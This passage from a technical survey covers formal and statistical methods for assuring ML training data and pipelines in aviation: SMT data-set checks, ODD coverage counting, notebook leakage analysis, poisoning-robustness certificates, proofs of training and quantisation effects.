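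| Quality | What it requires | What can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Recorded values and labels are close to the true ones | Logic for impossible values, remeasuring or relabelling a sample for the rest |
| Consistency | No record contradicts another record or a stated rule | Logic |
| Completeness | The data cover the ODD as finely as the requirements demand | Logic, once people have listed the conditions and divided them into bins |
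| Representativeness | The data have the same distribution as the conditions of use | Statistics, with information from outside the data set |
| Independence | The test set gives a fresh sample, unaffected by the choice of training data | Logic for shared records, knowledge of how people collected the data for the rest |

The NASA report *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024) calls completeness in this sense "internal". It assumes that the developers have identified every condition that matters.

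### Asking a solver about a data set

López, Labonne and Poletti, in *Toward Formal Data Set Verification for Building Effective Machine Learning Models*, showed in 2021 how to check such properties with an SMT solver. Their method, developed at Airbus, has three steps:

1. Write the data set as a formula. It states the number of rows m, the number of input columns n and the number of different labels l, then gives the value of every entry D[i][j] and every label O[i].
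2. Write the property as a second formula, such as m ≥ 100.
3. Ask the solver whether both formulas can be true together.

The first formula fixes every value in the table, so both formulas can be true together only if the data set has the property. The researchers' example has ten rows, so it fails the requirement of at least 100 rows because m = 10 contradicts m ≥ 100. The method goes wrong if the property mentions a quantity that neither formula fixes. For example, if "every entry lies between min and max" leaves min and max undefined, the solver can set them wide enough to make the property true.

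For balance between classes, López and colleagues require each class to have at least m/(βl) rows, where β sets how much imbalance is allowed. In the example, m = 10 and l = 3, so β = 2 requires at least 1.67 rows per class. One class has only one row, so the data set fails.

Data specifications can contain mistakes, as network specifications can. In the printed formula for the range check, i is a row and j is a column, but the limits i < n and j < m are swapped, because n is the number of columns and m the number of rows. For the ten-row, two-column example, the solver would check only the first two rows, along with eight columns that don't exist. A value of 50 in the third row would pass. The researchers report that the range property held at every data set size they tried, but a check with these limits gives little evidence of that. Another of their rules says that a property can't be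 both a house and an apartment. The formula requires the two entries to differ, so it also rejects an office, which is neither.

The experiments used up to about 120 rows on an ordinary computer, and the simpler checks took a fraction of a second. The coverage check requires every point in the input space to be within δ of at least one record. Suppose a single input ranges from 0 to 1, the records are at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.9, and δ is 0.2. The point 0.65 is 0.25 from the nearest record, so the data has a gap there, and engineers would know to collect more data around it. In the experiments, the solver always returned "unknown" on the coverage check because the researchers wrote the point to be found as an array. They suggest using separate numbers instead.

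A solver is also most useful for checking coverage, because coverage concerns points that are not in the table. López and colleagues acknowledge that short programs can check most of the other properties. A program can check the range of a million rows by reading each entry once, and it can find identical rows by sorting them. If the program is correct, its answer is as much a proof as the solver's.

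### Contradictions, and duplicates across splits

Two records contradict each other if they have the same inputs but different labels. López and colleagues state this property but do not test it. Exact matches are rare in sensor data, so a version that covers similar records is more useful, and it is directly related to stability.

Suppose two windows of bearing readings differ by less than δ but have labels of 40 and 90 hours, and the stability requirement allows the estimate to change by at most 5 hours within δ. The labels differ by 50 hours and the estimates by at most 5, so the two errors must add up to at least 45 hours. Any network that meets the requirement must therefore miss one of the labels by at least 22.5 hours. Either a label is wrong, or bearings with nearly identical readings can have such different lives, in which case the network needs another input to distinguish them.

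Duplicates matter most when one copy is in the training set and the other is in the test set. Splitting video frames at random makes this likely. Suppose engineers record 20 frames per second and assign each frame to the training set with 80% probability. The chance that neither neighbour of a test frame is in the training set is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, so about 96% of test frames have a nearly identical frame in the training set. A network that had only memorised its training images could therefore score well.

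Assigning each whole flight to either the training set or the test set prevents this, and a program can prove that no flight number appears in both. It can also prove that no test image lies within a chosen pixel distance of a training image, although that check may miss a copy shifted by one pixel. Neither proof establishes that the two sets are independent. If every flight used the same aircraft, camera and airport, the test images share those peculiarities with the training images. Agogino and colleagues also want confirmation that the training process never accessed the test data, which requires records of what the process read.

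### Counting the gaps in an operational design domain

Suppose the ODD for a runway camera lists six conditions: the sun's height, the sun's direction relative to the camera, the wetness of the runway, visibility, distance and approach angle. Dividing each into ten bins gives 10⁶ cells. A program can list exactly which cells contain no records.

Filling all million cells takes far more than a million records. If each record were equally likely to fall into any cell, a million records would leave about 37% of the cells empty, and filling every cell would take about 14 million on average. Real records cluster in common conditions, so the true number would be higher. Some cells may also describe conditions that are impossible or too dangerous to record, and engineers have to identify those separately.

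Pairwise coverage is a less demanding target, which requires the data to include every combination of bins for every two conditions. Six conditions form 15 pairs, and each pair has 10 × 10 combinations, so the data must cover only 1,500 combinations. Each record covers 15 of them.

In fact, 121 records are enough. Let a and b each run from 0 to 10, and for each choice set the six bin numbers to the remainders of

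a, b, a + b, a + 2b, a + 3b, a + 4b

after division by 11. Because 11 is prime, any two of these remainders determine a and b, so every pair of remainders appears exactly once for every two conditions. This covers eleven bins per condition. Changing each 10 to a 0 leaves ten bins, and all 1,500 pairs are still there.

Those 121 records leave at least 999,879 of the million cells empty. They also miss most combinations of three values, covering at most 2,420 of the 20,000 possible (20 ways to choose three conditions, each with 1,000 combinations of values). Suppose glare blinds the camera only when the sun is low, the aircraft is flying towards it and the runway is wet. Data that includes each pair of these conditions but never all three together can still pass the pairwise check.

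Even a record in every cell would leave gaps. One image gives little information about the rest of its cell, and the count leaves out any condition that nobody listed, such as dirt on the lens.

Agogino and colleagues describe another check, for whether the data cover the requirements. For each elementary condition in a formal requirement, the data must contain a case that shows how that condition contributes to meeting the requirement. For example, if a system must warn the pilot when an intruder is close or its transponder is silent, the data need one case where the intruder is close but its transponder is working, and another where the transponder is silent but the intruder is not close. A data set in which every close intruder also has a silent transponder would fail the check. A model checker can generate the missing cases for engineers to add to the data.

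### What the data alone cannot settle

A set of a thousand runway images, ten of which show fog, could represent an airport that has fog 1% of the time, but not one that has fog 20% of the time. A solver that receives only the images must give the same answer for both airports, so it can't prove that the images are representative. If engineers also supply the airport's share of fog, the comparison is simple arithmetic. But that share is an estimate from weather records, and next year's weather may be different.

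Labels can also be consistent but wrong. If every inspector has learned from a faulty manual to record small lightning burns as paint damage, the labels all agree and no rule detects a contradiction. An independent expert who hadn't learned from that manual could relabel 300 randomly chosen images. If the expert found no errors, the engineers could be 95% confident that at most about 1% of the labels are wrong.

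That figure comes from the 3/n rule, which gives a 95% confidence limit on the failure rate after n independent samples without a failure. Showing that a network fails at most once in a million inputs therefore takes about 3 million such samples. A single failure raises the limit to about 4.7/n, so the same claim then needs about 4.7 million samples.

The calculation assumes that the samples are independent, but images from the same flight share a runway, a camera and the weather. At 20 images per second, 3 million images is only about 42 hours of video, which could have come from just 50 flights. A cautious engineer would count flights rather than images, and 50 flights without a failure show only that the chance of a failure on a flight is at most about 6%.

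Engineers must also recognise every failure. If they overlook half, they need twice as many samples. They must not have used the samples to train the network or choose between versions of it.

Finally, the samples must have the same distribution as the inputs in service. The cost of breaking this assumption can be calculated. Let tₖ be the share of condition k in the test data, sₖ its share in service, and eₖ the failure rate in that condition, which is assumed to be the same in both. Then

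failure rate in service = Σ sₖeₖ ≤ (largest sₖ/tₖ) × Σ tₖeₖ.

The last sum is the failure rate under test conditions. Suppose testing has shown that this rate is at most one in a million, and fog makes up 1% of the test images but 10% of those in service. The largest ratio is then 10, so this mismatch weakens the bound to ten in a million in service. If the test images contain no fog, the ratio is infinite and the inequality gives no bound.

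Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. If a fault occurs on one flight in 10,000, a representative sample of 10,000 flights has a 37% chance of not containing it. Engineers who want a hundred examples of the fault must collect them deliberately, which makes the data less representative. The MLEAP Consortium calls this trade-off necessary, since a network can't learn rare cases properly unless they are overrepresented in the data. For testing, engineers can correct for this by measuring each eₖ separately and weighting it by sₖ, but they need another source for sₖ.

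### What the MLEAP project tested

MLEAP, the EASA research project, studied methods for assessing both qualities. Its partners reviewed more than 80 publications and tools, tried the most promising methods on familiar data sets, and then applied some of them to three aviation tasks: detecting damage in photographs of aircraft, transcribing air traffic control speech, and replacing the ACAS Xu lookup tables with a network.

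For the photographs, the MLEAP Consortium used Cleanlab, an off-the-shelf tool for finding labelling errors and poor images. Among 5,225 photographs of dents, it found 387 blurred images and 163 near-duplicates, but no exact duplicates. The counts do not show whether any near-duplicates were split between the training and test sets. Cleanlab also flagged three labels as probable errors, but manual inspection showed that all three were better than the model's predictions. The model had been trained on the same images that Cleanlab was checking, so the consortium drew no conclusion about the quality of the data.

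The lightning-strike collection had only 37 photographs, three of them in the test set. Even if the model got all three right, its true error rate could be as high as 63% at the 95% confidence level. Demonstrating the project's target of 95% accuracy for this task would take at least 59 correct answers in a row.

For speech, the partners used a checklist that compares groups in the data with groups in the population. The results for women depend heavily on which comparison is used.

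| Speakers | Women's share of the recordings | Women's share in the reference figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 25.3% | 4.9% |
| Pilots | 5.6% | About 5% |
| Controllers | 49.5% | 20% |

The data look unrepresentative overall but match the reference well for pilots. The overall reference figure also includes maintenance technicians, so it covers a slightly different population from the recordings. Accents probably matter more to a transcription system, but the partners could find no reference figures to compare with the 67 accents in the data.

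The same checklist gave contradictory results for ACAS Xu. The partners divided the distance to the intruder into four risk classes and counted how many of the table's 94 million entries fell into each. Almost 95% were in the "safe" class, beyond 2,000 feet, and none were between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The partners concluded that they had defined the classes badly and that defining them requires experts in collision avoidance. However, the report had already given distance a perfect score for coverage, saying that all four classes appeared in the data. Counting the entries before assigning the score would have shown that one class was empty.

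The consortium presents these results to demonstrate the method, not to judge the data. It concludes that most of the methods and tools do not address completeness or representativeness directly, and that their results need expert interpretation. It recommends combining methods applied before training, based on the ODD, with methods applied afterwards, based on the trained model's behaviour. If the model misses its targets, developers should return to the data. As a first step, the consortium suggests requiring developers to document whether they have ensured completeness and representativeness, which method they used and why, so that experts can judge the argument.

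### How much a formal domain helps

These findings support the view that data quality can only be assessed statistically. On this view, logic can be used to find clerical errors in a data set but helps little in deciding whether the data are good enough. The MLEAP Consortium observes that an objective estimate of completeness or representativeness requires knowing the exact extent and distribution of the phenomena in question, and developers rarely know these. ForMuLA also used statistics for its data checks.

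A formally defined operational design domain (ODD) can make gaps in the data explicit. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2025) propose a way to write one in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*. EASA distinguishes the operational domain of a whole system from the ODD of its learned component, which must be more detailed. Werner and colleagues define both in tables and derive the component's ODD from the system's domain and functions. Each ODD entry has a range and a distribution, so developers can check their data against it.

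The researchers, all at the German Aerospace Center, tried the method on PYCASX, a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compress large tables. They report a more detailed ODD than earlier work produced for the same task. The paper is an unreviewed preprint, and a more detailed ODD isn't necessarily complete. Collision avoidance is also a favourable case because most of the conditions are numbers that the network receives as inputs.

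Still, the reply is right about the conditions that the ODD lists. An empty cell is a definite gap in the data, where tₖ = 0 and testing gives no bound. Engineers need the list of cells to find such gaps. They can then collect data for the empty cell, or exclude it from the ODD and have a monitor reject such inputs. The MLEAP Consortium also mentions narrowing the ODD as an alternative to rebalancing the data.

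The statistical view is right about everything else, including conditions missing from the list and the true frequency of those on it. The case for it is also stronger with images. Agogino and colleagues note that engineers can easily trace measured inputs such as airspeed and altitude to the ODD, but doing the same for high-dimensional data is an unsolved problem. A photograph doesn't include a number for wetness or visibility, so a person or another program has to assign one, and the list of empty cells is only as accurate as those annotations.

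## Checking data preparation and tracing data errors into the model

A data set can pass every check in the previous section and still reach the network in the wrong form, because the preparation code changes it afterwards. That code is ordinary software, so software analysis tools can prove properties of it. Other errors are in the data from the start, and even correct code will pass them on. For those errors, we can ask how much they could have changed the trained model.

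### Following rows through a notebook

Many data scientists write preparation code in Jupyter notebooks, which consist of separate blocks of code called cells. Urban, Subotić and Drobnjaković (2025), in *Static Analysis by Abstract Interpretation Against Data Leakage in Machine Learning*, give an example that does the following:

1. Read a table of credit applications from a file.
2. Rescale the applicants' ages and loan amounts so that each column runs from 0 to 1.
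3. Split the rows into a training set and a test set.
4. Train a classifier on the training set.
5. Measure its accuracy on the test set.

Steps 2 and 3 are in the wrong order. Rescaling replaces each value v with (v − min)/(max − min), where min and max are the column's smallest and largest values. If the largest loan ends up in the test set, it has already affected every loan amount in the training set. This is data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the training process. It tends to make the measured accuracy too high.

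Urban and colleagues require the training and test data to be independent, meaning that changing one row of the input file may change either set but never both. For example, a file might have one column with the values 3, 9, 9, 9, where the first two rows are for training. If the program rescales the column and then splits it, the training data become (0, 1) and the test data become (1, 1). Changing the first value to 9 makes all the values the same, so the program turns them all into 0 and both sets change. If the program splits first and rescales each half separately, the same change affects only the training data.

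Nobody can test every possible file, so the proof uses abstract interpretation, which runs a program on summaries of its data instead of the data. Interval bound propagation, for example, summarizes each number as a range. Urban explains the idea with a shopping bill. Four items cost €2.25, €2.95, €3.65 and €5.35, and rounding each price up to a whole euro gives a total of €16. Anyone with €16 can certainly pay. Someone with €15 gets a false alarm, because the rounded total suggests they can't pay when the true total is €14.20. Rounding each price up to the next half euro instead gives €15 and removes the false alarm.

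For leakage, the summary of each table is a list of the rows and columns in the original file that may have affected it. Selecting rows shortens the list unless the table has already been rescaled, because rescaling makes every value depend on every row of the table. The table below shows the summaries for a file of 1,000 rows with the first 25 used for testing.

| Stage | Rescale, then split | Split, then rescale |
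| --- | --- | --- |
| After reading the file | Rows 0–999 | Rows 0–999 |
| After the first operation | Rows 0–999, now mixed | Test: rows 0–24. Training: rows 25–999 |
| After the second operation | Test: rows 0–999. Training: rows 0–999 | Test: rows 0–24. Training: rows 25–999 |
| Result | The lists overlap, so the analysis raises an alarm | The lists are disjoint, so there is no leakage |

The analysis is sound because it never leaves out a row that could matter, but it is incomplete because it stores rows as a range. For example, if a program trains on the even-numbered rows and tests on the odd ones, the ranges are 0–998 and 1–999, which overlap even though the two sets share no rows.

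The paper also gives a second form of the final check, which rejects training and test tables that come from the same file if either has been rescaled. Urban and colleagues call the two forms equivalent, but the two forms give different results for the notebook in the right-hand column above. The second form would reject it even though its lists are disjoint.

The definition of independence is also stricter than good practice. Engineers normally take the minimum and maximum from the training rows and use them to scale both sets, because inputs will be scaled the same way when the model is in service. Suppose the training values are 3, 6 and 9, and the test set contains another 6. Both sixes become 0.5. If the 9 changes to 15, both become 0.25. One row has then changed both sets, so this is leakage under the definition, even though no information has passed from the test set to the training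 set. Splitting first and rescaling each set separately satisfies the definition, but then the same loan can get different values in the two sets. Requiring only that no test row affects the training data would allow the normal practice and still rule out the faulty notebook.

### Leaks in real notebooks

Urban and colleagues built the analysis into NBLyzer, an open-source tool for checking notebooks. They ran it on 2,111 notebooks from four competitions on the data science site Kaggle, leaving out another 302 that the tool couldn't read. Users can run the cells of a notebook in any order, so the tool examined 7,378 possible runs. It raised 27 alarms, and four data scientists at Microsoft judged 25 of them to be real leaks.

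Ten of the 25 came from operations such as rescaling or averaging before the data was split. In the other 15, the training and test sets shared rows. One programmer, for example, used the row numbered "split" as both the last training row and the first test row. In other cases, the run skipped the cell that split the data.

An earlier analysis in NBLyzer had found only 10 of the 25 leaks. The paper describes this as an improvement of 60% more leaks, but 25 is 150% more than 10. The 60% is the share of the 25 that only the new analysis found.

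Both false alarms came from the function name "fit_transform". It can refer to rescaling, which mixes rows, or to replacing labels with code numbers, which the researchers treat as harmless. The tool doesn't track which kind of object the function belongs to, so it handles every call as if it mixed rows. It took less than a second on over 99% of the notebooks, fast enough to run while someone is typing.

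These results give little evidence about missed leaks, because the data scientists reviewed only the alarms. The soundness proof covers a small language for manipulating tables, while the tool has to handle Python. Urban and Miné note that practical tools are often sound only for part of a programming language, and that their developers must state the limits. NBLyzer ignores cases where two names refer to the same table, which occurred in 0.5% of the notebooks. It also relies on a hand-written list of the library functions that mix rows. The notebooks had 24 cells on average, but the experiments used NBLyzer's default limit of five cells per run, so they would have missed a leak that needs six cells to appear.

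The definition doesn't cover some kinds of leakage. In target leakage, an input column reveals the answer, as a repair date would if mechanics entered it only after a bearing failed. In group leakage, related rows end up in both sets, like the video frames in the previous section. *A Systematic Literature Review of Software Engineering Research on Jupyter Notebook* (2025) lists another kind, in which people repeatedly use the test data to choose between models. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), which describes a separate detector and came out before the new NBLyzer analysis, called leakage detection "a largely unexplored problem".

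### Data that a program ignores or takes for granted

Preparation code can also lose data without any error message. *An Abstract Interpretation Framework for Input Data Usage* (Urban and Müller, 2018) gives the example of the economics paper "Growth in a Time of Debt", where a programming error excluded some of the data from the analysis. Reinhart and Rogoff's paper was widely cited in political debates before critics found its flaws.

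Urban and Müller call an input unused if every result the program can produce remains possible whatever value that input has. Their example program decides whether a student has passed English, mathematics and science. After a failed English exam, it should set "passing" to false, but it sets "english" to false instead. A later line checks the mathematics mark again when it should check the science mark. The program runs normally, but the English and science marks have no effect on the result.

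Their analysis overestimates the set of inputs the program may use, so any input it reports as unused really is unused. If it reports no unused inputs, the program may still be ignoring some of its data, so the analysis can't rule this fault out. An input can also have some effect but far too little. Mazzucato, Campion and Urban (2024) developed an analysis that measures how much each input affects the result.

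Programs also rely on assumptions about their input files. *What Programs Want* (Urban, 2020) presents an analysis that infers these assumptions from the code alone. Its example program calculates students' average grades from a file that gives the number of students and then, for each one, a name, the number of classes and the grades. The analysis infers that both counts must be whole numbers of at least 0 and that every grade must be A, B, C, D or F.

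Suppose the file records one class for Emma, followed by two grades, an A and an F. The program reads only the A and reports an average of 4.0 instead of 2.0, with no error message. The analysis requires the program to read the whole file, so it detects a mismatch when the F is left unread, but it can't show whether the mistake is in the file or in the program.

The inferred conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A file that violates them will cause an error or a wrong result, but a file that meets them may also cause one. For example, a student with 0 classes meets the conditions as printed but makes the program divide by zero. Urban chose necessary conditions because sufficient ones could overwhelm data scientists with false alarms.

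### Normalisation outside the verified network

Scaling causes another problem when it happens outside the network that a verifier checks. Networks usually receive normalised inputs, and some produce normalised outputs, but engineers write requirements in physical units. One ACAS Xu specification requires the score for "clear of conflict" to be at most 1,500 when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away, the aircraft's own speed is at least 1,145 feet per second and the intruder's speed is at most 60 feet per second.

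The network doesn't output that score directly. The software calculates it from the network's raw output r as

score = 373.95r + 7.52.

The raw output must therefore satisfy r ≤ (1,500 − 7.52)/373.95, or about 3.99. If someone mistakenly gives the verifier 1,500 as the limit on r, even a correct proof would be useless, because a raw output of 100 satisfies that specification although the score is over 37,000.

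The inputs need the same care because, as in the earlier vibration example, changing their scaling changes which physical conditions a proof covers, even if the specification file stays the same.

Alberti, Bobot and colleagues (2025), in *The CAISAR Platform*, call this mismatch an embedding gap. CAISAR is an open-source tool that lets engineers write a specification in physical units, so anyone reading it can see what the numbers mean. The specification also includes the formulas for normalisation, which CAISAR adds to the network as extra operations before sending the combined network to one of several existing verifiers.

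The verifier PyRAT settled six of ten ACAS Xu specifications when they were written with scaled limits, but only two when they were written with physical units, and it ran out of time on the rest. Another verifier, nnenum, answered all ten with scaled limits but only seven with physical units, because it crashed on three. The Python version of Marabou did worst, reporting counterexamples to four specifications that hold.

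Alberti and colleagues attribute the overhead to the way CAISAR adds the formulas, as many small operations on single numbers, whereas verifiers work best on large tables of numbers. The mathematics doesn't require this. If the first layer computes W·N(x) + b, where the normalisation N subtracts a mean m and divides by a range s, then

W(x − m)/s + b = (W/s)x + (b − Wm/s),

with the division by s done separately for each input. Changing the weights and constants of the first layer therefore gives the same function in exact arithmetic, with no additional operations. In either form, someone must still check that the software in service uses the same m and s as the specification.

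### From possible data sets to possible models

Correct code can't recover a reading that a sensor never recorded. If engineers can say what the missing or doubtful values might have been, they can write down a set S of possible data sets, one of which is the true one. Training on each would give a set of possible models,

M = {the model trained on D : D in S}.

A prediction is certain if every model in M makes it. This property concerns changes to the training data, unlike local robustness, which concerns changes to the input of one fixed network.

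For example, suppose someone fits the line y = wx by least squares to two records. The first is (1, 2). The second is (2, y), where y is known only to lie between 3 and 5. The best slope is

w = (1 × 2 + 2 × y)/(1² + 2²) = (2 + 2y)/5.

This rises steadily with y, from 1.6 at y = 3 to 2.4 at y = 5, so M contains exactly the slopes in [1.6, 2.4]. At x = 1 the model predicts w. The prediction is therefore certain to be below 2.5, but it is not certain to be above 2, because y = 3 gives 1.6.

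"Certain" here means only that the doubtful value makes no difference. The prediction can still be wrong if the real relationship isn't a straight line through zero, or if the true y is outside the assumed range of 3 to 5, such as 6. A person has to justify that range, perhaps from the accuracy of the instrument.

### Decision trees with some bad records

With real data, the difficulty is the number of possible data sets. If up to 10 of 100 records might be bad and nobody knows which, there are about 19 trillion ways to remove them. Drews, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni addressed this for decision trees in *Proving Data-Poisoning Robustness in Decision Trees* (2020). A decision tree classifies an input through a series of questions such as "is the vibration above 5?". The training algorithm chooses the question that best separates the classes, divides the records by their answers and repeats this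 on each part.

The method trains on all possible data sets at once. It represents them with a set of records T and a number n, which together stand for every data set made by removing up to n records from T. When a question divides T, the same limit n applies to each part.

Suppose the path for a bearing ends with 60 training records labelled "worn" and 20 labelled "sound", so the tree classifies the bearing as "worn". Removing 39 of the "worn" records leaves 21 against 20, so the classification can't change unless at least 40 records are bad.

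But the bad records may also have affected which question the algorithm chose. The method therefore follows every question that could have been the best for some data set in S. Suppose a second possible question leads to 45 "worn" and 30 "sound" records. With n = 10, the worst cases for the two questions are 50 against 20 and 35 against 30, so the answer "worn" is certain. With n = 20, the second case could become 25 against 30, so the method can't prove anything.

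Keeping all these possibilities takes more computing resources as trees get deeper, and the experiments used trees with at most four levels of questions. Each proof also covers only one input. One task, telling handwritten ones from sevens, has 13,007 training images. If 64 of those might be bad, there are about 10¹⁷⁴ ways to choose them, so retraining on every possibility is infeasible.

Removing records covers wrongly added data, but records may also be missing or have the wrong label. Meyer, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni extended the approach to these cases in *Certifying Robustness to Programmable Data Bias in Decision Trees* (2021). Users can describe the kind of error they suspect, combine several kinds, and restrict them to one group of people. The number of errors that can be present without affecting a prediction depends on their kind. In the example with 60 "worn" and 20 "sound" records,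 the prediction stays the same with up to 39 missing "sound" records but only up to 19 wrong labels, because correcting a wrong label both removes a "worn" vote and adds a "sound" one.

### Linear models

Wrong labels are easier to handle in linear regression, because the prediction is a weighted sum of the labels. For the model y = wx, raising the label of record i by 1 raises the prediction at x by

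x·xᵢ/(x₁² + … + xₘ²).

If at most k labels are wrong, each by at most Δ, the largest possible change in the prediction is therefore Δ times the sum of the k largest absolute values of these weights. In the two-record example, the weights at x = 1 are 0.2 and 0.4, so one label that is wrong by 1 can change the prediction by at most 0.4. In *The Dataset Multiplicity Problem* (2023), Meyer and colleagues later used this linearity to analyse label errors exactly, and found that many predictions on real data sets were not certain under reasonable assumptions about the errors.

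Missing inputs are harder. If the second record is (x, 4) with x between 1.5 and 2.5, the slope is (2 + 4x)/(1 + x²), which isn't linear in x. *Learning from Uncertain Data* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) handles such cases by writing each uncertain number as a central value plus multiples of shared unknowns. Sets of numbers written this way are called zonotopes. In the original example, y = 4 + e, where e lies between −1 and 1, and the slope is w = 2 + 0.4e. Because the same e appears in both formulas, related errors can cancel.

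Shared unknowns can also describe a fault that affects the whole data set. Suppose the labels should have been 2 and 4, but a script may have shifted both by the same amount e. The slope is then

(1 × (2 + e) + 2 × (4 + e))/5 = 2 + 0.6e,

and lies between 1.4 and 2.6.

Zhu and colleagues apply gradient descent, a training method that improves a model in small steps, to the whole zonotope at once. They derive a formula for the set the steps converge to, so they don't have to simulate infinitely many steps. When the calculation multiplies two unknowns, the method replaces the product with a slightly larger set that is easier to describe. The resulting range of predictions is sound but may be too wide, and the method works only for linear models.

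### Networks trained by gradient descent

Neural networks have no simple formula that links the data to the final weights. Sosnin, Müller and colleagues therefore follow the training process itself in *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024). Their method keeps a range for every weight and repeats the following steps for each batch of training examples:

1. For each example, bound the gradient (the direction and size of the correction it calls for) over all weights in the current ranges and all permitted changes to the example.
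2. Assume that the n examples that could do the most damage are the bad ones, and add up the bounds.
3. Use the total to update the range of every weight.

After training, the ranges contain the weights that any of the possible data sets would have produced. A verifier can then bound the predictions for all of these weights. If a bad example can contain anything, its gradient can be arbitrarily large, so training must cap the size of each gradient.

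The ranges tend to grow with every step, as the two-record example shows. The squared error is (w − 2)² + (2w − y)², and its gradient is 10w − 4 − 4y. With a step size of 0.05, each step replaces w with

w − 0.05(10w − 4 − 4y) = 0.5w + 0.2 + 0.2y.

Starting from w = 0, the true range of slopes approaches [1.6, 2.4], which is 0.8 wide. Plain intervals instead bound w and the gradient separately, then subtract one from the other. This ignores that a large w has a large gradient, which would pull it back. The width then grows from d to 1.5d + 0.4 at each step and reaches about 45 after ten steps.

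The simplified form on the right removes the problem here, but in a network the gradient depends on all the weights in a complicated way. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz address this instability in *MIBP-Cert* (2025) by giving an optimisation solver the exact relationships within each training step. This gives tighter bounds but takes more computation.

Sosnin and colleagues tested their method on predicting household energy use, classifying medical images and steering a car. For the medical and driving tasks, they started with a network already trained on trusted data and certified only the fine-tuning that followed. The guarantee holds only for fixed starting weights and a fixed order of examples, so it doesn't cover a second training run with a different random seed.

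*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the effect of wrong labels without following individual training steps. Very wide networks behave almost like a simpler kind of model whose training has a known solution, so the effect can be found by solving a mixed-integer programming problem. The answer is exact for the simpler model, and how well it applies to a real network depends on the network's width.

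Another approach changes how the system is trained so that the proof is easy, much as randomised smoothing does for changes to an image. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2021) divides the training data into separate parts, trains one network on each, and takes a majority vote. Adding or deleting a record affects only one part, and so at most one vote. If 40 of 50 networks vote "worn" and 10 vote "sound", 14 bad records could at worst change the count to 26 against 24, so up to 14 cannot change the answer. For at least half of the test images, the method tolerated over 500 added images on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, but only nine on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. Each network is trained on only a fraction of the data, which lowers its accuracy.

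The vote gives no protection against a faulty script that shifts every label by ten hours, because the fault reaches all 50 networks. Any method that assumes only a limited number of bad records has the same weakness. That assumption suits a few mistyped values or an attacker who can add a small amount of data. A preparation error usually affects thousands of records in the same way, so a single unknown shared by all of them describes it better. So far, this approach works well mainly for linear models.

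### Cryptographic proofs of training

A company can use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that it trained a model as it claims, without revealing its data or weights. It first publishes one commitment to the data and another to the model. These are short codes that reveal nothing about the data or the model but prevent the company from changing either later. The company then produces a proof that the declared training procedure, applied to the committed data, gives the committed model. Anyone can check the proof without repeating the training.

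Proofs of training are slow to produce. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents a system called Kaizen. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters and batches of 16 images, Kaizen took 15 minutes per training step to produce the proof. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take over 100 days. Checking the proof took only 130 milliseconds, regardless of the number of training steps.

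These proofs differ from the certificates above in what they establish. In the two-record example, a company could commit to the records (1, 2) and (2, 5) and prove that the best slope for them is 2.4. The proof would be valid even if the second label should have been 3, and it would not show how much the slope depends on that label.

The two kinds of evidence can support each other, though. A certificate about possible data sets depends on knowing which data and training procedure produced the model, and a cryptographic proof can establish this. If the declared procedure includes the preparation code, the proof can also show that this code ran on the committed raw data. It would confirm that the credit notebook rescaled the table before splitting it, but someone would still have to recognise that as a mistake.

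## Keeping proved properties in the inference model

Engineers seldom deploy a trained model on the kind of computer used to train it. Training needs powerful graphics processors and large software libraries, whereas an aircraft may carry a small embedded processor with strict limits on time, memory and power. Engineers therefore convert the trained model into an inference model for the target hardware. The inference model must keep the trained model's behaviour and verified properties, a requirement called semantics preservation.

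Most verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, which a computer with a fixed number of digits cannot evaluate exactly, even if the model is never converted. A proved property therefore has to hold despite both the changes engineers make on purpose and the rounding that every processor does.

### What changes on the way to the target

Conversion starts with export, which writes the network to a file that other software can read. A common format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which describes a network as a graph of operations. Export also switches the network from training to inference, as Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues explain in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024), the report of EASA's second project with Daedalean. Dropout, which disables random neurons during training, has to stop, and batch normalisation has to use fixed constants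 instead of averages over the current batch. If export leaves batch normalisation in training mode, the network's answer for one image depends on the other images in the batch.

Operations with the same name can also differ between training frameworks. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* (Gauffriau, De Albuquerque Silva and Pagetti, 2023) gives the example of max-pooling, which replaces each small window of values with the largest one. If the windows don't fit the image, the framework adds blank cells. Keras adds them only on the right and at the bottom, while PyTorch adds them on every side. For example, if the row 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 is split into windows of two cells with one blank on the right, the windows are (1, 5), (2, 4) and (3, blank), which give 5, 4, 3. With a blank at each end, they are (blank, 1), (5, 2) and (4, 3), which give 1, 5, 4. A faithful conversion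 has to write the padding out as a separate layer.

The next changes are graph optimisations, such as merging two operations or replacing 20 × 3 × 2 with 120. These can change the rounding but not the real-valued function, and Cima and colleagues expect it to be easy to prove that the function is unchanged.

Quantisation does change the function. It replaces floating-point numbers with small integers, which need less memory and simpler circuits. A value x becomes

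q = round(x/s) − z,

where s is the step size and z shifts the range. Spreading the 256 values of an 8-bit integer over the range from −1 to 1 gives s = 2/255, so rounding moves each value by at most s/2, or about 0.004.

The range matters more than the rounding. In static quantisation, engineers run representative data through the network, record the values in each layer and use them to set s and z. Suppose the largest value recorded in one layer is 6, and a rare input in service produces 9. The inference model cuts this to 6, an error of 3 that could not have appeared with any input in the recorded data. Dynamic quantisation recalculates the range for every input, which slows inference. Quantisation-aware training simulates the rounding during training, so most of the loss in accuracy appears before anyone verifies the model.

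Pruning removes weights that contribute little, and engineers usually train the network further afterwards. In an example that Cima and colleagues cite, pruning a VGG16 network removed about 30% of its arithmetic and changed its error rate from 6.75% to 6.60%. But two networks with the same error rate can make different mistakes, so engineers would have to repeat any robustness proof on the pruned network.

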